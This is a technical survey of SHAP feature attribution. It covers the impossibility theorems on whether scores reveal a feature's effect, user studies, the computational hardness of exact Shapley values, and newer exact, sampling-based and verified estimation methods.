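The average of $(X-1)^2$ is 2 (the variance, which is 1, plus the squared distance from the mean to the peak, which is also 1), so the average output is 0. The score therefore equals the output at every $x$, while the slope of the curve is $-2(x-1)$.

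| $x$ | Output | Score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

The people at $x=0$ and $x=2$ both score +1, but the first would gain by raising $x$ and the second by lowering it. The score depends on the curve's height at $x$ and its average height, which don't determine its slope at $x$.

The person's guess would have been right in a linear model, where the score is $\beta(x-\mu)$ and $\mu$ is the feature's average. Anyone who knows $\mu$ can divide that score by $x-\mu$ to recover the slope $\beta$. In this example, the same division at $x=1$ gives a slope of 2, but the true slope is 0.

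Kumar and colleagues add that choosing a more desirable point of comparison doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a bank approves only applicants who have both a high income and savings. Compared with an approved applicant, someone with neither gets a score of −1/2 for each feature, yet changing either one alone would not get them the loan. The effect of changing one feature by itself is only one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages.

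### Complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem in these examples is general for a large family of methods. Here $\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)$ is the score that a method gives feature $j$, and $\mu$ now stands for the distribution of reference cases, which can be the training data or a single baseline input.

A method is *complete* if it satisfies local accuracy with the average output over the reference cases as the base:

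$$\sum_j\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

A method is *linear* in their sense if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model:

$$\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=\Phi(f_j,\mu_j,x_j),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the distribution of feature $j$ alone. (Elsewhere "linearity" usually refers to sums of whole models.)

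Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients when the model is smooth enough. If a model uses only feature $j$, the two properties together require feature $j$ to score $f(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f(X_j)]$, as in the example with the curve, and every other feature to score zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional version of SHAP to future work because it would need a different proof. But when the features are independent, the two versions give the same scores, so the theorem covers both.

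### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose a user wants to know whether the model's output rises or falls with income near an applicant's current income. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The user has two candidate descriptions of the model's behaviour, $g_0$ and $g_1$, for values of feature $j$ within a distance $\delta$ of $x_j$. Let $\mathcal F_0$ be the set of models that match $g_0$ there and $\mathcal F_1$ the set that match $g_1$. The user applies a rule $h$ that takes the scores and returns the probability of deciding for $g_1$.

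*Specificity* is the chance of correctly keeping $g_0$ when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the chance of correctly deciding for $g_1$ when that is true. Both take the worst case over the models in question:

$$\text{Spec}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\big[1-h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\big],\qquad \text{Sens}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(\Phi(f,\mu,x)).$$

A perfect rule would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Someone who ignores the scores and chooses $g_1$ with probability $\tau$ has a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1-\tau$. These always add up to 1, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by random guessing.

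### The theorem and its proof

The first of the theorem's two assumptions is that feature $j$ can take a continuous range of values around $x_j$, and that some reference cases lie within that range but more than $\delta$ from $x_j$. If the reference cases are training data, one such case is enough.

The second is that the class of possible models, $\mathcal F$, contains every function that follows $g_0$ (or $g_1$) near $x_j$ and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks built from the common ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can reproduce any such function exactly if they are large enough and the local behaviour is piecewise linear.

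Under these assumptions, Theorem 3.3 gives

$$\text{Spec}\le 1-\text{Sens}$$

for every complete and linear method and every rule $h$. In words, no way of reading the scores guarantees a better result than guessing. This applies at any input $x$, for any feature and any pair of behaviours.

The proof keeps the model fixed near $x$ and changes it elsewhere to give the score any chosen value. For example, suppose the only feature is income in tens of thousands of dollars, spread evenly between 0 and 10 in the population, and the applicant's income is 5. Two models behave in opposite ways between 4 and 6.

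| Income $t$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | $-1$ | $1$ |
| 4 to 6 | $t-5$ | $5-t$ |
| Above 6 | $1+\beta(t-6)$ | $-1+\beta(t-6)$ |

Both models return 0 for the applicant and have an average output of $0.8\beta$, so income's score is $-0.8\beta$ in both. That score is +4 when $\beta=-5$, −4 when $\beta=5$, and zero when $\beta=0$. Yet a small raise helps the applicant in Model A and hurts them in Model B.

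The general proof uses the same method, with a model that depends only on feature $j$, follows the chosen behaviour near $x_j$, and has an adjustable slope on one side. By the first assumption, some reference cases lie on that side, so changing the slope changes the average output at a constant rate. Exactly one slope therefore produces the desired score, and by the second assumption the resulting model belongs to $\mathcal F$.

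Take one such model from $\mathcal F_0$ and one from $\mathcal F_1$ with the same scores. Any rule $h$ must return the same number $r$ for both. The specificity can be at most $1-r$ and the sensitivity at most $r$, so their sum is at most 1.

None of the earlier objections to SHAP applies here. Models A and B each have only one feature, so there are no interactions, correlations or impossible inputs. They would also pass the check that Enouen and Liu propose, since an additive model reproduces each of them perfectly.

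### Recourse and spurious features

*Recourse* means advice on how to get a better decision. Bilodeau and colleagues consider an easy version of the task, in which one only has to tell whether the output is higher on average just above $x_j$ or just below it. Models A and B differ in this respect, so the theorem applies, and a positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature will raise the output.

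The second task is to detect *spurious features*, which a model ought to ignore. A hospital might check whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Here $g_0$ is an output that stays at zero as the feature changes, and $g_1$ is one that reaches a size of at least $\varepsilon$. Again the scores can be identical, so a score of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues (2021) inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover that case, because a criterion is either applied or not, and the proof needs a feature with more than a few possible values. But the inference is still unsafe, because in the two-feature regression tree discussed earlier, $x_1$ scored zero even though changing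 it from 1 to 0 moved the output from 1 to 3/2.

Recourse also conflicts with robustness, the often-desired property that a small change in the input never changes the scores much. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no single attribution method can be robust and also always point towards available recourse. Suppose an applicant succeeds when a feature is at most −1 or at least 1, and can change it by up to 1.2. From −0.5 only a decrease is enough, and from 0.5 only an increase, so the score must be negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5. If it changes smoothly, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it indicates neither direction even though at least one would work. Fokkema and colleagues discuss returning several attributions for the same input as one way around this.

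This difficulty arises near inputs where the best direction switches, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies at every input.

### The contrast with the gradient

The *gradient* lists the slope of the output with respect to each feature at $x$. It does not use the reference cases, so the model's behavior far from $x$ does not affect it. In the income example, it is +1 for Model A and −1 for Model B, whatever $\beta$ is.

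Bilodeau and colleagues state that for a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient detects whether the output responds to a feature with a sensitivity and specificity of 1, while complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing. The claim about the gradient is too strong as printed, because it fixes one neighbourhood for all the models in a class. A rich class contains a model that is flat for half the distance to the neighbourhood's edge and then rises steeply. Its gradient at $x$ is zero, like that of a model that never responds. The claim holds if the neighbourhood can be chosen separately for each model, or if all the models share a limit on how quickly their slopes can change.

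Günther, Szabados and colleagues reach a matching result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). They call an explanation *informative* if the models that share both the prediction and the explanation are, as a group, less able to fit random labels than the models that share only the prediction. By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but become informative when the slopes are bounded and can't change too fast.

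Even with limits of that kind, SHAP scores don't always show the direction of a feature's effect. When $\beta=0$, Models A and B are mirror images with slopes no steeper than 1, and rounding their corners symmetrically changes neither average. Both models still get scores of zero, though the gradient distinguishes them.

### How often the sign is wrong

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also work out an average over a very simple class of models, $f(x)=ax^n-x$ with a fixed power $n\ge 2$. They draw $a$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and explain the input $x=1$. If the average of $X^n$ is between 1/2 and 1, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope with a probability between 25% and 50%. (The proof also needs $X$ to average zero, a condition missing from the proposition.)

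Take $n=2$ and a feature with mean 0 and variance 0.75. At $x=1$ the slope is $2a-1$ and the score is $a/4-1$. The slope is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5, but the score is positive only when $a$ exceeds 4. The score therefore has the wrong sign whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which is 31% of the time. Someone who ignored the score and always answered "the output falls" would be wrong almost exactly as often.

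### Tests on trained networks

Training might still produce networks for which the scores work well. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight public datasets. Five were tables, covering wine, credit approval, chess endings, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone. The other three were image collections, including the MNIST digits. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test inputs. They examined every non-categorical feature in the tables and ten randomly chosen pixels in the images.

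They found the correct answers by running the networks. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the input and changed only that feature, by evenly spaced amounts of up to 10% of its range in either direction. For recourse, the correct answer was "up" if the average output was higher when the feature was increased than when it was decreased. For spurious features, the network counted as sensitive to the feature if its output varied more than it did in 80% of comparable perturbations of other inputs.

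The decision rules compared a score with a threshold. A score above the threshold meant "up" in the recourse task, and a score whose absolute value exceeded it meant "sensitive" in the other task. Bilodeau and colleagues tried 40 thresholds and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate, so guessing appears as a diagonal line.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. The experiments also tested three methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input: the gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. On tabular data, these three sometimes did much better than guessing, but in many cases they failed too. On images, all the methods were comparable to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simpler, which would make the local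 slope a better guide to the model's behaviour a little further away. Varying the size of the neighbourhood from 1% to 50% of the range gave similar results.

The recourse rule puts SHAP at a disadvantage. In a linear model with a positive coefficient, everyone whose feature value is below average has a negative score, so the rule gives the wrong direction, "down", for all of them. If the features are symmetric around their averages, the rule does no better than guessing, even for linear models. Dividing each score by the feature's value minus its average would give the right direction. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME return slopes, so they don't need this correction.

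The results for Integrated Gradients fit this explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues tried two baselines, one with every feature at its average and one with every feature at its minimum, and the minimum baseline generally worked better. No feature value is below its minimum, so with that baseline a positive score in a linear model always means a positive slope.

The rule for spurious features uses absolute scores, so it avoids the problem with signs, and SHAP did poorly on that rule too. That result is therefore the stronger evidence on tabular data. The evidence on images is weaker because exact scores for single pixels would have taken too long to compute, so the SHAP program estimated them by blocking out groups of pixels.

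### Comparison with an average

A defender of SHAP can reply that its scores were never meant to predict the effect of a small change. Kumar and colleagues describe them as answers to the question "why $f(x)$ rather than the average?", and the +2 at the top of the curve is the correct answer to that question. The +2 also means that if the person at $x=1$ swapped $x$ for a value drawn at random from the population, the output would fall by 2 on average.

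Chen, Janizek and colleagues introduce their loan test by saying that rejected applicants may want to know what they would have to change. In the test, marginal scores successfully predicted the effect of moving features to their average values. This doesn't show that the scores would help an applicant who can change a feature only a little, or one assessed by a model more complicated than a logistic regression.

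The average can also be the wrong comparison for someone seeking recourse. In a credit example from *Rational Shapley Values* (2021), the average predicted chance of approval is 70%, and Ruth, an applicant, is at 73%, just under the bank's threshold. Her ordinary scores add up to +3 points, so they explain why she is above average, but she wants to know why she is below the threshold. The paper compares borderline applicants like her with the top quarter, whose predictions are at least 76%. Her scores then have a negative total, which reflects her shortfall. But Theorem 3.3 holds for any group of reference cases outside the neighbourhood, so a better comparison still doesn't guarantee that the scores show which way to change a feature.

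Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies when the user knows only that the model belongs to a rich class, such as large neural networks. But a user who knows that the model is linear can recover each feature's slope from its score, unless the feature is exactly at its average.

Günther and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and informative for trees whose depth has a known limit. The scores at $x$ depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one value with $x$. A deep enough tree can isolate those inputs in tiny leaves and output almost anything for the rest. The explanations are also uninformative for additive models built from deep trees, even though each score there equals the difference between a feature's own term and that term's average.

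An explanation that is informative in this sense might still not show which way the output moves when a feature changes. The proof for shallow trees uses only the sum of the scores, which together with the prediction reveals the model's average output. Unless a developer also vouches that the model is simple, or that its explanations are stable around the input, Günther and colleagues consider current explanations of single predictions meaningless and doubt that they could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

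### Running the model on changed inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by querying the model. To find out how changing a feature affects the prediction, one can change it and run the model again. Baseline Shapley does the same calculation if the baseline $b$ differs from $x$ only in that feature, since the feature's score is then $f(x)-f(b)$.

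They also calculate how many runs are enough to detect a spurious feature. Suppose the output can't change more than $L$ times as fast as the feature. If the output moves by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a range of length $\delta$, it must also move by some amount at every point in the range closer than $\varepsilon/L$ to that place. A user who runs the model at $n$ random points in the range and reports an effect if the output moves at all will never raise a false alarm, and will detect a real effect with a probability of at least

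$$1-\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

The paper uses $2\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$, which overlooks that the largest effect may be at the edge of the range. With $L=1$, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, ten random runs succeed at least 89% of the time. Three evenly spaced runs, at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the range, always succeed.

The number of runs needed rises steeply when features have to change together, as the pixels of a watermark might. For ten features and the same numbers, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 random runs give a sensitivity of over 90%. Allowing for effects at the edges raises this to about 22 million runs. A regular grid with three values per feature needs only $3^{10}$, or 59,049, runs and is certain to find the effect. They prove that no method of choosing the runs can avoid exponential growth in the worst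 case. The guarantee also requires a known limit $L$, which users of a large network may not know.

Like marginal scores, direct runs can use inputs that never occur, because they change a feature on its own. They also show only how the model responds. If a higher income would lead an applicant to take on more debt, the real change in the prediction will differ from the change in the run.

### Studies with users

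The theorem concerns what a careful reader could infer from the scores, but actual readers may infer something else. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Kaur and colleagues examined how data scientists used interpretability tools, including the SHAP package. Many misunderstood what the analysis represented but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

The largest recent test of different versions of SHAP is the 2026 audit *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Its 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, judged cases from five datasets about topics such as credit, maternal health and card fraud. They saw the model's risk score and usually a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The charts used eight different definitions of an absent feature, while the rest of the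 screen stayed the same. Some cases had no explanation, for comparison.

No version of the explanation made the participants' decisions reliably more accurate. The estimated odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Explanations also didn't speed up the most time-consuming reviews.

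The odds of a higher confidence rating rose by 58% with conditional scores, by 55% with scores whose baselines were altered inputs that received a different prediction, and by 49% with scores whose baseline was the average input. Ordinary marginal scores had no clear effect on confidence. The researchers warn of *automation bias*, in which people rely on a system more than its help justifies.

Part of this result may come from how the researchers computed the scores. They trained neural networks to approximate each version within milliseconds. The approximation picked the same top feature as a much slower reference calculation only 63% of the time for conditional scores and 53% for the version with altered inputs. These were the two least accurate approximations, and both versions were among the three that raised confidence most.

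Participants classified cases as risky or not, so the audit doesn't measure how well people can use scores to choose a change. A review by Rong and colleagues, cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), found that user studies often disagree about how explanations in general affect trust, understanding and performance.

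## Logistic regression and circuits: when exact scores can be computed

Like most users of SHAP, the people in that audit saw approximate scores, because exact scores can take too long to compute. A model with $M$ features has $2^M$ coalitions, and the worth of each coalition is an average of model outputs. If the features are independent yes-or-no values, a program that directly follows the definition adds up $3^M$ model outputs, or about 3.5 billion for 20 features. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features.

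Some models allow a shortcut for computing exact SHAP scores. Linear SHAP, for example, needs only one multiplication per feature. Around 2020, two groups of researchers worked out which kinds of model have such shortcuts and which almost certainly don't.

### Scores and counting

Complexity theorists call a problem *tractable* if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Many counting problems, such as counting the inputs that make a logical formula true, probably aren't tractable. The class #P ("sharp P") contains the problems of counting solutions that are each quick to check. A problem is *#P-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in #P, and most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists. #P-hardness describes the worst case as inputs grow, so a #P-hard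 calculation can still be quick for a particular model.

If a model returns 0 or 1 and all $2^M$ inputs are equally likely, its average output is the number of inputs with output 1, divided by $2^M$. By local accuracy, subtracting all the SHAP scores from the prediction gives this average. A fast way to compute the scores would therefore also be a fast way to count the inputs with output 1.

Conversely, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when features are independent, a fast way to compute a model's average output gives a fast way to compute its SHAP scores.

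Their method uses the fact that the Shapley weights depend only on the size of a coalition, so one total for each size is enough. Suppose that every feature equals 1 in the input. Let $p_i$ be the probability that $x_i=1$, and let $g$ be the model's output with $x_i=1$ minus its output with $x_i=0$. Let $T_k$ be the sum, over all coalitions of $k$ other features, of the expected value of $g$ given those features. The score is then

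$$\phi_i=(1-p_i)\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\frac{k!\,(M-k-1)!}{M!}\,T_k .$$

To find the totals, one changes the population. For some number $z>0$, each of the other features takes its value from the input with probability $z/(1+z)$, and otherwise varies as before. This amounts to picking a coalition at random, so the average of $g$ in the new population, $E_z[g]$, mixes all the coalitions in known proportions:

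$$(1+z)^{M-1}E_z[g]=T_0+zT_1+\dots+z^{M-1}T_{M-1}.$$

Using $M$ different values of $z$ gives $M$ equations, which are enough to find the $M$ totals. Each equation needs two averages of the model's output, one with $x_i=1$ and one with $x_i=0$. With 30 features, a score takes 60 averages instead of about a billion worths.

For example, take the selector that returns $x_2$ if $x_1=1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1=0$, with all inputs equally likely. Changing $x_2$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if $x_1=1$ and has no effect otherwise, so $g=x_1$. For $z=1$, 2 and 3, the average of $x_1$ in the new population is 3/4, 5/6 and 7/8. Multiplying by $(1+z)^2$ gives

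$$T_0+T_1+T_2=3,\qquad T_0+2T_1+4T_2=7.5,\qquad T_0+3T_1+9T_2=14 .$$

The solution is $T_0=0.5$, $T_1=1.5$ and $T_2=1$. The score of $x_2$ is therefore $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac13\cdot 0.5+\tfrac16\cdot 1.5+\tfrac13\cdot 1\right)=0.375$, as the definition gives.

### Why logistic regression is hard

When features are independent, the average output of a decision tree is easy to compute by multiplying each leaf's output by the probability of reaching it and adding the results. The average is also easy to compute for linear regressions and sums of trees, so all of these models have tractable SHAP scores. Logistic regression does not have tractable SHAP scores, although it is one of the simplest models in use. It turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability with the curve $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$.

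Van den Broeck and colleagues prove this by using a logistic regression to count the ways of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, a problem known to be #P-hard. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, each group should sum to 3. Give the model three yes-or-no features, one for whether each number is in the first group, and let its output be

$$\sigma\big(m(x_1+2x_2+3x_3-3.5)\big)$$

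for some large $m$. The output is then almost 1 if the first group sums to more than 3 and almost 0 otherwise. Three of the eight possible groups sum to more than 3, so the average output is about 3/8. Every unequal split has exactly one heavier side, so those three groups and their complements account for six of the eight. The other two, {3} and {1, 2}, are the equal splits. With a long list of large numbers, nobody knows a fast way to count them, so nobody can have a fast general method for the average or for the scores.

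The hardness depends on the scale of the output. If a lender explains the log odds instead of the probability, a logistic regression is a weighted sum, and the Linear SHAP formula gives exact scores directly. The hard cases also require weights with many digits. When the weights are small whole numbers, a program can tabulate how often each sum occurs. Létoffé and colleagues mention similar shortcuts for calculating voters' power in weighted voting.

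The same theorem makes exact scores #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid units, because each such unit is itself a logistic regression.

### Features that depend on one another

If features are dependent, conditional scores can be hard to compute even for a model that just returns one of its inputs. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a distribution in which one variable, such as a disease, influences several symptoms that are otherwise independent. The model returns 1 if the disease is present. Each coalition's worth is the probability of the disease given certain symptoms, which is easy to compute. But deciding whether the disease's score exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard, so a fast method would also solve a large class of search problems for which most researchers believe no fast method exists.

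Computing exact conditional scores is still #P-hard in general when the distribution is a table of training data, even though one pass through the table gives the model's average output.

Tree SHAP's original branch-weighting rule does not always give the exact conditional average, although Lundberg and his co-authors had presented the algorithm as exact. Suppose the data contain (0, 0) twice, (0, 1) once, (1, 0) once and (1, 1) twice, and the tree splits on $x_1$ first. Two of the three cases with $x_2=0$ have $x_1=0$, so the conditional average given $x_2=0$ is $\tfrac23f(0,0)+\tfrac13f(1,0)$. The rule instead gives both outputs a weight of 1/2, because half of all six cases have $x_1=0$. By the hardness result, no repair could make the algorithm exact for all trees and keep it fast, unless the whole class of counting problems is tractable.

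### A fast algorithm for circuits

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a direct algorithm for computing exact SHAP scores for a large class of yes-or-no models with independent features. It represents a model as a *Boolean circuit*, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit must be *decomposable*, meaning that the inputs to an AND gate never depend on the same feature, and *deterministic*, meaning that at most one input to an OR gate is 1 at a time. Decision trees qualify because each path to a leaf is an AND of answers and no case can follow two paths. These circuits can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent tree.

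In one of their examples, a conference accepts a paper if it follows the guidelines and either has a deep theoretical result or, failing that, offers both a new framework and nice applications. The paper being explained has every feature except the deep result, so the conference accepts it. Each feature is present in half of all papers.

The algorithm works upwards from the features and gives each gate a list of numbers. Entry $\ell$ is the gate's expected output, summed over all coalitions of $\ell$ features below the gate. The rules are short:

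- A feature with probability $p$ and actual value $e$ has the list $(p,e)$.
- A NOT gate subtracts each entry from the number of coalitions of that size.
- An OR gate adds its inputs' lists, after an adjustment if they involve different features. This works because the inputs are never 1 together.
- An AND gate combines lists $a$ and $b$ into $\sum_j a_j b_{\ell-j}$. Its inputs share no features, so their expected outputs multiply, and every coalition splits into a part from each side.

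To score the new framework, the program does this twice, once with that feature set to 1 and once with it set to 0.

| Number of other features known | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total with a new framework | 3/8 | 3/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total without one | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Difference | 1/8 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 1 |
| Shapley weight | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

The weighted differences add up to 15/32. Learning that the paper has a new framework raises that feature from its average of 1/2 to 1, so its score is half of 15/32, or 15/64. The other scores are 23/64 for following the guidelines, 15/64 for the applications and −9/64 for the missing deep result. The four scores add up to 11/16, which is the prediction minus the average output of 5/16.

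If each arithmetic operation counts as one step, the running time is proportional to the number of connections in the circuit times the square of the number of features. The algorithm also works for features with more than two values.

Arenas and colleagues prove that both conditions on the circuit are necessary. Without determinism, for example, the class includes every list of alternative conditions, such as "income and savings, or savings and a guarantor", where an applicant can meet both alternatives at once. Exact scores for such lists are #P-hard to compute. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee an estimate within, say, 10% of the true score, or reliably tell which of two features has the larger score.

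Sampling can still limit the absolute error. A program can draw a random feature order and a random case, run the model with and without the feature, and record the difference in output. For a yes-or-no model with independent features, the average of about 74,000 such differences is within 0.01 of the true score with 95% probability, however many features there are. That is accurate enough for a score of 0.3 but not for one of 0.001, which may be typical in an image with hundreds of pixels.

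### The definition or the estimate

A SHAP score can look odd because of how it is defined or because the program estimated it badly. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish between how a method removes features and how it estimates the resulting Shapley values. Taking more samples can reduce only the estimation error. An exact algorithm removes that error, so anything still odd comes from the definition, including its value function and the data it uses.

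Huang and Marques-Silva originally set out only to test the SHAP software against the exact algorithm for circuits, but they found both kinds of error. The software's rankings didn't match the exact ones, and the obvious remedy for that is a better estimator. But no estimator can fix the other error, because the exact scores themselves disagreed with relevance.

Estimation error can also hide the fact that, by definition, exact conditional averages can give credit to an unused copy of a feature. Tree SHAP's branch-weighting rule gives the copy no credit, which many people would find sensible, but only because it gets those averages wrong.

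Huang and Marques-Silva argue that, unless P = NP, no score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features can be tractable for all deterministic and decomposable circuits. SHAP scores, by contrast, are tractable for those circuits. Identifying the relevant features is easier for decision trees, because a polynomial-time algorithm can do it by finding all the contrastive explanations.

### Differences between value functions

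The results from 2020 and 2021 concern conditional scores, which equal marginal ones only when features are independent. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares all three common value functions. The table gives its results for features that follow a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next and influences each value. Such models can represent independent features and any finite dataset.

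| Model | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | Tractable | Tractable | Hard |
| Collections of trees that vote on a class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Sigmoid networks and recurrent ReLU networks | Hard | Hard | Hard |

For the models in the top row, marginal scores avoid a calculation that probably can't be done both quickly and exactly. This is a practical reason to prefer them, but it doesn't show which version answers the user's question. The first two rows differ because of additivity, which lets a program score each tree in a sum separately. If the trees vote and the model returns only the winning class, the output is no longer a sum.

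Computing exact scores is hard for neural networks even in the baseline version, but tractable for some restricted kinds. In a *binarized* network, all weights and activations are −1 or +1. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) prove in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that exact marginal scores for such networks are tractable if the width of the layers has a fixed limit. Limiting the number of layers instead does not make them tractable. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for several other kinds of model, including Gaussian processes and graph neural networks.

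*QuadraSHAP* (2026) computes scores for games in which each feature multiplies a coalition's worth by its own factor, as in a product of independent features with nonzero averages. The user chooses the largest error allowed in any feature's score, and choosing zero gives the exact scores.

### Error guarantees for sampling

Users of other models still depend on sampling. *Shapley Values* points out that if the features' contributions simply add up, Kernel SHAP gives exact scores once its sample contains enough different coalitions. Its sampling error therefore comes from interactions between features.

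*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) studies how the sample size must grow with the number of features, $n$. Under certain conditions, a sample of order $n\log^4 n$ is sufficient for the standard formula for Kernel SHAP's error to be a good approximation. For LeverageSHAP, which is more likely to sample coalitions with a large potential influence on the regression, the order is $n\log^2 n$. Both grow far more slowly than $2^n$, but the results omit constant factors, so a user can't calculate from them how many samples to take.

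*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) introduces OddSHAP, which reduces the work of estimating Shapley values by fitting only the odd part of the game. Any game is the sum of an even part, in which every coalition has the same worth as its complement, and an odd part, in which the two worths are equal in size but opposite in sign. The even part doesn't affect the Shapley values, because reversing the order in which features arrive reverses the sign of each feature's contribution, so the contributions cancel when averaged over all orders.

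For a single explanation, an error bar may be more useful than a growth rate. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) improves Kernel SHAP by never drawing the same coalition twice, and estimates the variance of each score by resampling. These error bars measure only the uncertainty from sampling coalitions, so a score can have a narrow error bar and still be wrong if the program has estimated the conditional averages badly.

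### Verified bounds for neural networks

Methods for verifying neural networks can prove that an output stays within certain limits for a whole range of inputs. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses these methods to put guaranteed limits on marginal and baseline scores. The paper's program, VeriSHAP, starts with all the coalitions that feature $i$ could join and calculates lower and upper limits on the feature's contribution to any of them. The feature's score must lie within the same limits.

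These limits are usually too wide at first, so the program picks another feature and separates the coalitions that contain it from those that don't. If the initial limits are −0.2 and 0.6, the split might give limits of 0.1 and 0.2 for one group and 0.3 and 0.5 for the other. The two groups have equal total weight, since the other feature comes before $i$ in half of all orders, so the score must be between the averages of their limits, 0.2 and 0.35. The program keeps splitting until the range is narrow enough or the limits meet at the exact score. For a linear model they meet immediately. In the worst case the program has to examine every coalition.

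Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on networks trained on public tabular datasets, with 100 background cases. The SHAP package's exact method, which lists every coalition, was faster for up to about a million coalitions, or 20 features, but ran out of memory beyond that. The table gives VeriSHAP's median times on four larger problems. The percentages are the largest possible error of the midpoint between the limits, relative to the network's output. A dash means the program ran out of memory or took more than ten minutes.

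| Features | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 81 seconds | 213 seconds | 316 seconds |
| 27 | 37 seconds | 322 seconds | – |
| 30 | 49 seconds | 322 seconds | – |
| 60 | 13 seconds | – | – |

The program couldn't find tight limits for three other datasets with fewer than 60 features. A 10% limit is also less informative when there are many features. If 60 features shared the output equally, each would get less than 2% of it, so the limits might not show whether a typical score is positive or negative.

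The largest exact result is for an image of a handwritten digit, which Boetius and colleagues divided into 64 patches, with zero as the baseline. The patches form more than $10^{19}$ coalitions, but VeriSHAP found the exact scores in 34 seconds because the network's output was constant over large groups of coalitions.

A single run of a sampling method is still much faster on the tabular data, so the exact scores are most useful for checking how accurate such methods are. On a network that classifies mushrooms, VeriSHAP took 25 seconds to find the exact scores. Running Kernel SHAP 100 times to see how much its estimates varied took 346 seconds at the largest sample size that fitted in memory, and the estimates didn't reach the same accuracy. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP in these tests. TreeMSR, another recent estimator, did well on some datasets and badly on others, an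 inconsistency that hadn't appeared in its earlier tests on tree models.
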